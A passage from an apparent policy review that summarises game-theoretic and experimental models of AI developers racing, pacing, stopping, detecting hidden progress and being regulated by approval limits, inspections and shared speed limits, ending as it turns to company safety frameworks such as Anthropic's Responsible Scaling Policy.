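Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted where cooperation would break down. An expensive chip costs its buyer a net 95 cents, after the 5 cents it earns back. If the line could lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Buying it is worthwhile only if 15/*w* is more than 0.95, so *w* must be less than about 16. The students faced a coordination problem below that limit and a prisoner's dilemma above it. Cooperation collapsed between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as predicted.

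Uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups still cooperated when they knew where the threshold was but not how bad crossing it would be. A later review of such experiments, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

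These groups shared a danger but were not racing, since nobody won a prize for contributing least. A race would add another reason to cheat, so cooperation was probably easier for these groups than it would be for AI developers. The results also suggest that agreeing on how bad an AI disaster would be is less useful than finding out which level of capability would cause it.

A regulator can set a precise approval threshold even when scientists cannot locate the real danger. Such a limit deters developers only if breaking it reliably brings a penalty and regulators can measure where each developer stands. The students who knew the danger line stayed on the safe side because crossing it would certainly cost them money. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was exact, yet for years American agencies could not agree whether Soviet explosions had exceeded it. Where the natural threshold is too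 uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

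## Models of pacing when progress is hidden

In most of the models so far, racers choose their level of safety once, so those models leave out how a developer would respond to a rival that speeds up in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and observe each other, sometimes after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

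### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

The two firms face no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, they share a hazard that stays level or grows as the frontier moves further ahead, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*. If the frontier has already passed the threshold, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

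A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(*aA* − *bB*), where *a* measures how strongly the firm's own capability raises its profit and *b* measures how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at the rate *r*.

The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the effective hazard *h*. If the hazard stayed constant at *h*, a race starting at the safety threshold would be worth the same to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

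### When firms would pace

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*) with no risk, so the present value per unit of current profit is 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)). If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate *a* − *b*, but a disaster may end them, so the value is 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*). Racing is worth more when *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the extra profit growth from racing together. Pacing cannot last in that case. Either firm can secure at least the racing value by itself, because its rival can never overtake it.

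If one firm races while its rival keeps pacing, the racing firm's profit grows faster than under joint pacing by (1 − *g*)*a*. This increase is larger than when both firms race because the rival does not speed up too. The table shows the results, with the cutoffs for *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone.

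| Effective hazard *h* | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

Between the cutoffs, both firms are better off if both pace, but each would gain by racing if its rival never responded. If they had to choose once and for all, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing can survive because each firm can see the other speed up and respond by speeding up too. Racing can also survive, because a firm that slows down against a rival that always races loses ground.

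Above the upper cutoff, racing is not worthwhile even against a rival that never responds. Always racing is also no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would do better to slow down at the safety threshold for a while. But Fudenberg and Koh compare only two strategies here, so they have not shown that firms in this regime must end up pacing.

In the middle regime, whether a leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with *r* = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader is at the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, and their formulas give 0.370 if the rival then paces too. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will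 do the same, so fairly weak reassurance is enough, as in the simple coordination game.

Pacing also has to begin early. Once both firms are past the safety threshold, pausing means giving up growth while the danger continues, so they will pause only if safety can catch up soon. With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.7, two firms level with each other would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.07 units of time, or about 0.12 with a hazard of 0.9. An approval threshold introduced after developers have gone well past the safe level would therefore need enforcement, even if every firm could see what the others were doing.

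Cooperation between firms can be unsafe for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that when *a* is greater than *r* + *h*, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing and waiting. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but the frontier goes past the safety threshold. The firms accept this risk because they consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

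### The longest lag that permits pacing

So far, the firms have seen each other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time *L* before deploying it. Until then, the rival cannot see the model, and the model brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces pulls ahead at speed 1 − *g*, so it leads by *L*(1 − *g*) when the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are moving at top speed.

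How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the hazard. Take *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5 again, with a constant hazard *h*. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

(1 − *E*)/(1.5 + *h*) + *E*/(2 + *h*), where *E* = exp(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*).

The first term covers profits before the rival responds, and the second covers profits afterwards. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. The lag that still permits pacing is longest when cheating is also worth 0.4. For a hazard of 0.7, this happens when *E* is about 0.648, which gives a lag of about 0.20.

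| Hazard | Value if both race from the start | Longest lag that permits pacing | Cheat's lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | Unlimited | No limit needed |

With a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.4, cheating would be worth about 0.420, or 5 percent more than pacing. At hazards of 1.0 or more, the lag no longer matters, because a firm would not want to run ahead of safety even if its rival never found out. Secrecy therefore does the most damage at intermediate levels of danger, where firms would like to pace but only the threat of a response stops them from cheating.

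The lags are in the model's own units of time and can't be read as months or years. With a discount rate of 3, a payment one unit away is worth only about 5 percent of a payment today. If firms discounted the future at 10 percent a year, one unit would be 30 years and a lag of 0.20 would be about six years, but the profits of two pacing firms would take more than 40 years to double, which does not describe the AI industry.

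The direction of the effects is more informative. With the hazard held at 0.7, slower safety progress (*g* = 0.4 instead of 0.5) cuts the longest tolerable lag from 0.20 to 0.07. Faster progress (*g* = 0.6) raises it to 0.55, and at *g* = 0.65 or above, any lag is tolerable. Stronger rivalry also lengthens the tolerable lag, even though enmity makes the static race more dangerous. Raising *b* from 1 to 1.5 increases the limit to about 0.31, because the firms then gain less from racing together and a firm that cheats loses more when its rival responds.

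Even a very short lag does not ensure that firms will pace, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every positive lag, including when the hazard is above 1.0. A firm that slows down alone from a level start loses profit without reducing the danger, because its rival keeps pushing the frontier forward.

This does not contradict the earlier result that always racing fails above the upper cutoff, because Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test for hidden progress. They check only that neither firm would gain by choosing a different strategy at the outset. The earlier test also required a strategy to make sense in every situation that might arise, including when one firm is ahead.

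### When stopping is final

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also preferred this but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model of why reaching one might be so hard.

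This model, published a month before the other one, assumes that each firm advances at full speed until it stops and then cannot restart, on the grounds that rebuilding teams and infrastructure is costly. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops first keeps the profits from what it has built, but its rival's further progress erodes them.

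If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier stops between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, much like a monopolist. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it believed that its rival, now at the same level, would advance no further. This firm is too optimistic because it ignores the rival's further progress, so if even it would stop, the hazard outweighs everything it could gain by continuing.

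The upper bound holds because a firm left racing alone at that point would prefer to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will stop as soon as it notices. Neither has to fear being left behind, so neither races past that point.

Competition can still advance the frontier a long way. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the value of a firm's market grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of its technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The table shows their bounds for different degrees of rivalry, measured by how strongly a technological lead affects a firm's market share.

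| Effect of a lead on market share | Lower bound on the frontier | Upper bound on the frontier | Hazard at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

When a lead has no effect on market share, both firms stop at a hazard of 1.0. As a lead affects market share more, the upper bound on the stopping point rises steadily, and the firms may continue until the hazard is several times higher. The lower bound eventually falls, because a firm whose rival never advanced would soon have nearly the whole market and little left to gain.

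These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the hazard continues at the level it has reached. Stopping then no longer removes the danger the firms have already created, so what limits them is how much a further advance would raise the hazard. In the example above, the formula gives no upper bound when a lead has an effect of 1 or 2. This does not prove that firms would race for ever, but the original reason to expect them to stop no longer applies.

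### Learning late that a rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stopped first makes no progress while its rival advances, and both remain exposed to the shared hazard. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

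In their main numerical example, the hazard is constant at 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and the parameters *a* and *b* are 0.5 and 0.25. Stopping together at once is worth 10 times current profits, while racing for ever is worth only about 1.2 times. Yet racing for ever is an equilibrium when the average detection lag is 15 units or more. With a shorter average lag, the firms always stop eventually, unless a disaster happens first. This requirement is lenient, because at an average lag of 15 a firm that stops has only a one-in-16 chance of being noticed before a disaster.

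Even with faster detection, the firms do not stop immediately, because each would rather stop second, after seeing its rival stop. With an average lag of 0.1, stopping second instead of first raises a firm's payoff by about 0.6, while each unit of joint delay lowers it by about 7.5. A firm will therefore keep waiting only if it expects its rival to stop within roughly one average lag. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

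### Trust in a rival's rationality

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if stopping were in its interest. Suppose instead that each firm might be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. The table gives the boundaries for the same numerical example, with an average detection lag of 2.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
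|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They always race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | They may stop together at once, and seldom both race for ever |

In the high-trust zone, the probability that two rational firms both race forever falls quickly as trust rises. It is at most about 4 percent if each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be rational.

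The boundaries are so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, which justifies trying even when the chance of success is small. But the world can still be unsafe when trust is high, because a single firm that never stops will eventually cause a disaster in this model. If each firm has a 90 percent chance of being rational, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the two is not. If each has a 50 percent chance, that figure rises to 75 percent.

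Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can make it easier or harder for rational firms to stop, depending on how they do it. If they try to stop at the same time, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for that proof, so simultaneous stopping becomes harder to sustain. If one firm instead stops first and hopes its rival will notice and follow, faster detection shortens the time it is stopped while the rival continues, which makes going first more attractive.

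The example shows both effects when each firm gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If the average lag is longer than about 2.3, the firms can stop together. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, waiting for proof is too tempting and going first is too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, a firm can risk going first. If the chance given to the rival is below about 5 percent, going first is too risky even with instant detection.

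In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. That paper is about discovering that a rival has sped up, which allows a firm to punish cheating, whereas the other is about confirming that a rival has stopped, which also gives a firm a reason to wait. A reporting rule that quickly exposes unauthorised progress should therefore be more reliably useful than one that only confirms halts.

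### What the assumptions mean for approval thresholds

Both papers concentrate on two equal firms. In the static model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect when each laboratory keeps its own computing power. Two laboratories each put 11 percent of it into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in the maximum of 95 percent. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent (the assumed value) with three, and 81 percent with four.

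The upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms, but it may offer less protection. If each firm at the frontier adds its own risk, the bound depends only on the hazard from one firm, because the last firm to stop would face only its own hazard. With five equally dangerous firms, the total hazard just before they stop could be five times what a lone firm would accept. A regulator setting an approval threshold therefore needs to consider how many developers will reach it, as well as how dangerous each one is.

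Pacing faces a different difficulty when firms are unequal. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to hold back while the follower catches up at full speed. A capability-based approval threshold has the same effect, since it stops the leader and lets everyone else reach the threshold. The leader has to give up its advantage, and the follower has to be willing to slow down once it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies another bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two.

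A more important assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. The model also assumes that pacing along it carries no risk. If pacing carried some risk, firms would compare that hazard with the hazard of racing. In the worked example, both firms prefer to pace only if the hazard of racing exceeds that of pacing by at least 0.5, so a pacing hazard of 0.3 would require a racing hazard of at least 0.8. Firms that disagree about where the threshold is could also mistake each other's honest pacing for cheating.

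*Racing to Ruin* does not assume that anyone knows where the danger threshold is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest reading the hazard as the chance that the next advance will cross it. On this reading, no speed of development is safe, and only stopping ends the danger. An approval threshold then has to rest on a judgement about how much risk to accept, because no evidence can show that the next step is safe.

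In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety also advances at a speed that the firms do not affect, and faster safety progress then always favours pacing. Gan's results are less encouraging. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but the laboratories respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66 percent. The laboratories in Gan's model commit to a fixed level of research, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. They might respond differently if they could observe one another more closely.

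When a regulator decides how far firms may go, the permitted level can also rise more slowly than safety knowledge, so the fixed speed *g* depends partly on how quickly reviewers work. Slow reviews of harmless work can waste time and weaken compliance. If the permitted level is well below what is already safe, a firm that exceeds it faces little extra danger and has more to gain.

A fixed lag simplifies the calculation but is unlikely in practice. In Gan's model of a paused race between two countries, the time left to respond to a secret advance keeps shrinking, so the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive. In the main example, voluntary cooperation remains worthwhile only until month 18.9.

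Firms can also choose how long to keep a model internal, and they may use it during that time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model brings no profit or danger before deployment. If an internal model speeds up research, the cheat's lead will be larger than *L*(1 − *g*). If an internal model is dangerous in itself, approval has to come before training, as the comparison with drugs suggested, and this would also shorten the lag. Evaluators working inside the companies, whom Fudenberg and Koh mention as one way to reveal internal progress, would shorten it too.

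Neither paper includes a regulator. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that one firm's restraint can slow its rivals without regulation, but Gan finds that rivals respond only partly. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord would not slow the race.

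A regulator could make longer detection delays tolerable by imposing a penalty that outweighs the lead a firm gains by cheating before it is caught. It could also order all firms to stop on the same day and check that they had, so that none had to stop before its rivals. If one firm would never stop voluntarily, its rivals can learn this sooner through better monitoring, but only someone with the power to halt its work can end the danger.

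## Models of approval limits and of a shared speed limit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only when they benefit from doing so. A regulator with the power to stop them has to decide how far they may go while knowing less than they do about the danger. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that works reasonably well whatever the firm learns and however much risk it is willing to take.

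### A limit that moves with the evidence

In one model, a firm raises the level of a technology and cannot lower it again. A higher level is better if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful, and nobody knows at the start which it is. The firm and the regulator both learn as development proceeds, and the firm sees everything the regulator sees and perhaps more. The firm is also less cautious than the regulator, either because others would bear part of the harm or because it is in a race.

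An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being harmful, and that a harmful one shows signs of danger at a rate of 0.5 per step. Of 100 such technologies, 50 are safe, and about 32 of the 50 harmful ones show signs of danger within two steps. Since 50 of the remaining 68 are safe, a firm that has seen no signs of danger after two steps should be about 73 percent confident that its technology is safe. If the firm requires only 70 percent confidence, it takes the next step. A regulator that required 90 percent would stop, because the chance of harm is still more than one in four.

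Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The firm becomes confident enough to continue, but not confident enough to satisfy a regulator who knew the same facts. They prove that, without a strict limit, the regulator's worst case takes this form, and each uneventful step leaves the firm just willing to take another. This pattern is realistic when the danger is a rare disaster, because most of the time nothing happens. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that, without strict regulation, learning a little can be worse than learning nothing.

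A tax on risky development is a poor remedy. The regulator could set it so that the firm would choose the right level of development given everyone's initial beliefs, but the firm's growing confidence would later outweigh the tax. A small difference in the firm's caution can then determine whether the worst-case loss is limited. In one example, the regulator's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. The worst-case loss stays limited if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, but grows without bound as the technology becomes more powerful if it is 1.4.

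The proposed solution is an "adaptive sandbox". The firm may develop freely up to a limit but not beyond it, with no tax or subsidy. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own evidence. It raises the limit when new evidence is reassuring and lowers it when the evidence is worrying.

Below the limit, the firm is free to respond to bad news. Because the firm is less cautious than the regulator, any news that makes it want to stop would make the regulator want to stop too. A subsidy could keep the firm going after such news, and a tax could make it abandon work the regulator would want to continue. At the limit, the firm's private opinion no longer counts, which protects the regulator when the firm is only weakly optimistic.

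The limit also stops a firm with excellent private reasons for confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this drawback because the regulator cannot tell such a firm from a weakly optimistic one. Asking the firm doesn't improve the guaranteed result, since in the worst case the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. But verifiable evidence can move the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to the phases of drug trials.

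In this model, a regulator has no good reason to relax a limit once a firm has reached it, because a firm that wants to continue may still be only weakly optimistic.

The rule deals with hidden evidence, but a limit on the level of development works only if the regulator can see what level the firm has reached, and the model assumes it can. The model also ties learning to development, so a halt ends both. Real regulators can keep testing existing systems during a halt, so stopping sacrifices less than it does in the model.

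### Who does the testing

The sandbox model has only one firm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two, each of which can deploy an AI system immediately or test it first and deploy later. The first to deploy wins a larger share of the market. Competition can make both deploy too early, especially if the first-mover advantage is large and the two systems are similar. But if tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, each firm may prefer to let the other find out whether deployment is safe. Fewer firms then deploy early than would maximise their joint profits. A stricter approval rule would help when firms deploy too early, but would make things worse when they are already waiting for each other.

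They also describe work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who argue that a regulator cannot set the right tax without knowing what the developer believes about the danger, and so propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

Firms may also give up on testing if approval is too hard to get. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) find that a regulator should accept weaker evidence than it would otherwise want when a product would greatly benefit people other than its maker. When those benefits are small, the regulator should keep its own standard and use liability to discourage excessive testing. In a 2021 revision, they used this result to argue for earlier approval of covid vaccines and protection from lawsuits.

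In both models, someone can withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful. Lenient approval is much harder to defend if the first failure could be irreversible.

### Contracts that rely on self-reported progress

A developer's own reports are more useful when the person receiving them controls the money and knows how such work normally proceeds. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) models a funder who pays a developer to complete a project in two stages. The funder can verify the finished project, but only the developer knows when the first stage is complete. The developer can also secretly divert the money, which halts the work. The paper cites a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had come across false reports.

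A single final deadline works badly because a developer still in the first stage shortly before the deadline has almost no chance of completing both stages, and does better to keep the remaining money for itself. The funder could add an earlier deadline for the first stage and cut off any developer that missed it, but the developer would then falsely claim to have met it.

The best contract in the model has a soft deadline. The funder pays without asking for reports until that date, and then asks whether the first stage is complete. If the developer says yes, it gets a fixed and fairly short time to finish the project, after which the funding ends. If not, it goes on probation. The funder keeps paying but may cancel the project at a random moment, so waiting is always risky. If the developer reports during probation that the first stage is complete, it gets the same fixed time to finish.

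A developer that has completed the first stage has good reason to report it, because it risks cancellation if it doesn't. A developer that hasn't completed the stage could falsely claim that it has and collect funding until the final deadline. The funder makes the time between the report and the final deadline just short enough that lying is worth no more to the developer than working honestly on probation.

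Suppose each stage takes a year of honest work on average, the finished project is worth ten years of funding, and the developer can keep everything it diverts. Green and Taylor's formulas then give a soft deadline after about two years and a final period of about 16 months. On probation, the chance of cancellation is about 6 percent a month. A developer that lied about its progress would collect 16 months of funding. An honest developer on probation has a 57 percent chance of completing the first stage before cancellation. Completing it would be worth about 28 months of funding to the developer, so honesty is also worth about 16 months. The project succeeds about 83 percent of the time.

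The funder can do slightly better by making a progress report mildly burdensome to submit, for example by requiring paperwork. It does worse if it prevents the developer from observing its own progress.

A developer near an approval threshold may want to understate its progress, because a report brings a review or a halt, whereas the developer in Green and Taylor's model wants to overstate its progress, because a report ends its probation. A regulator could still make silence risky, as in Green and Taylor's model, by randomly inspecting developers that report nothing and letting those that pass review sell their products. Copying the model's final deadline would be unwise, because haste does no harm in the model, but in a safety-critical race a deadline would press developers to hurry when the work is most dangerous.

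### How likely detection has to be

Random inspections deter cheating only if they are likely enough to uncover it. Let *G* be what a developer gains by cheating successfully instead of complying. If detection removes this gain and adds a penalty *F*, and the probability of detection is *q*, the developer expects (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*. Cheating does not pay if

*q* ≥ *G*/(*F* + *G*).

With *G* = 30 and *F* = 70, a 30 percent chance of detection is enough. The same rule gives the three-in-eight threshold in the simple two-developer race, where the gain is 30 and the loss is 50.

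Inspectors who have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation each month have a 47 percent chance of finding it within six months. This is well above the 30 percent needed to deter cheating, but the cheat's lead may be irreversible by then. If the lead becomes irreversible after three months, and the cheat can ignore any penalty after that, only detection in the first three months matters. The chance of that is 27 percent, so cheating pays. The table shows how the necessary penalty depends on the time available for detection, for a gain of 30.

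| Months until the lead is irreversible | Chance of detection by then | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 270 |
| 3 | 27% | 81 |
| 6 | 47% | 34 |
| 12 | 72% | 12 |

Gan's model of a paused race between two countries contains the same condition. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating without a response, and 1.0 from a return to open racing. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so complying is better when the chance of detection is above about 32 percent. If the other country has 12 months to respond, inspectors need only about a 3 percent chance of detecting the cheating each month.

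This kind of deterrence relies on a country calculating that cheating is against its interests. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

The penalty also has to be one that somebody would impose. In Gan's game, the penalty is the other country's return to racing. The main example assumes that a race between the two carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, which is low enough to make the threat believable. If that chance is 80 percent, as in Gan's simulation of the race, the leader would rather let the cheater race alone than join in, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating at first. After about six months, safety research has made racing safe enough for the threat to become believable, but the agreement can then last only until about month ten, when monitoring becomes too expensive.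 Fines or trade restrictions would be more believable threats, because a government could impose them without adding to the risk of catastrophe.

### A common speed limit for three laboratories

Gan models three competing AI laboratories to explore how much safety a limit could bring if everyone obeyed it. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that fixes the share of computing power each may use for capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the probability to about 6 percent.

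These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of laboratories come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example puts the risk under strict safety reviews at 40 percent, and Gan uses that figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. Half of the hazard in the race comes from having powerful systems and half from building more powerful ones.

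Gan also assumed a value for being early, chosen so that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into capability research. With this value, a laboratory a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

In the model, another month's delay is justified under the common rule if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which is one month's interest at 3 percent a year. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the fear of losing the prize. Another 0.005 comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard its speed adds.

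The table gives the results of removing each cause of haste, along with two versions of the common rule.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early brings no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
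| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two causes of haste reinforce each other, so removing either one slows the laboratories a great deal. Perfect liability would have an effect like that in the second row, because each laboratory would have to account for all the hazard it added, but no company could pay the damages from such a catastrophe.

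The more modest common rule may be more practical, because it achieves about two fifths of the full rule's reduction in risk with less than a quarter of the delay.

Research would continue even at a share of 0.06 percent, because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than a laboratory's entire computing power at the start. Such a small share would make the rule very hard to police. A laboratory that secretly raised its share to 1 percent would advance about four times as fast as the rule allowed, and to catch it, inspectors would have to notice that less than a hundredth of its computing power had been diverted.

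Devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk much less without a shared speed limit. If every laboratory raises the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in a race falls from 75 to 54 percent. If the laboratories also follow a shared speed limit, the risk falls to about 4 percent.

Gan repeats the calculation assuming a 25 percent probability of catastrophe in the race, which the common rule reduces to 3.8 percent. The laboratories spend 0.72 percent of their computing power on capability research, which by Gan's formula makes the period last about 48 months. The rule still removes most of the risk, but it lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of the risk of 5 to 10 percent, though their questions are not about a full-speed race. Gan's method cannot reproduce the assumed race if its probability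 of catastrophe is below about 12 percent.

The best speed also depends on whose interests count. Gan's rule maximises the laboratories' combined payoff. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI, which would favour going faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour going slower.

Gan further assumes that the danger ends when the period does. This kind of assumption can greatly change the result. In the two-country model, the probability of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but 79 percent if the second country then completes its own development.

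### When the limit binds only some racers

When only one laboratory slows down, risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Most of this reduction comes directly from the slow laboratory, whose third of the hazard almost disappears. If the others carried on as before, Gan's formula would give a risk of about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by only another four points because they are still competing with each other for the prize.

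If one laboratory shows restraint, its rivals might even speed up. When the laboratories start level, a small act of restraint has this effect if the prize is less than three times what each laboratory would be worth without the prize. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it and, in this model, the others could not respond.

A rule that binds every laboratory in one country leaves out foreign competitors. In Gan's two-country model, the leader starts six months ahead, and the worldwide probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader's laboratories adopted the 0.06 percent share, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

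The lowest constant share that keeps the leader in front, 0.85 percent, reduces the worldwide probability only to 72 percent. A share of 2.5 percent reduces it to 57 percent, the lowest any constant share achieves when safety spending stays the same. Some additional speed helps because the period ends sooner, so the follower does less dangerous work. If the leader spends 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the worldwide probability falls to 41 percent. A national rule can therefore reduce the danger substantially, but the probability remains far above the 6 percent in the model without a foreign rival.

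### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, the incentive to race would also disappear if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. All of them would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also make every other laboratory's systems more powerful and so increase the hazard from all of them, and the laboratory would take that whole increase into account. The laboratories would then choose the same pace as under the shared speed limit, without being required to.

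This requires complete and immediate publication. A delay gives the discoverer a head start, and a laboratory that keeps research private regains its reason to hurry. A regulator would therefore still have to look for hidden progress. Published findings would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out. Gan is concerned with AI escaping its developers' control, so the calculation does not include the harm that other people could do with the published findings.

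## Thresholds, delays and waiting periods in frontier AI

In late 2026 no government limits the speed of AI research the way the common rule in Gan's model does. The leading American companies decide for themselves when to stop, under safety frameworks they wrote and can change. A framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company intends to have in place when its models reach them. This resembles staged approval, except that each company reviews its own models.

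### What the companies promise

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy divided AI systems into safety levels, each with its own protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the right protections in place before reaching the next level.

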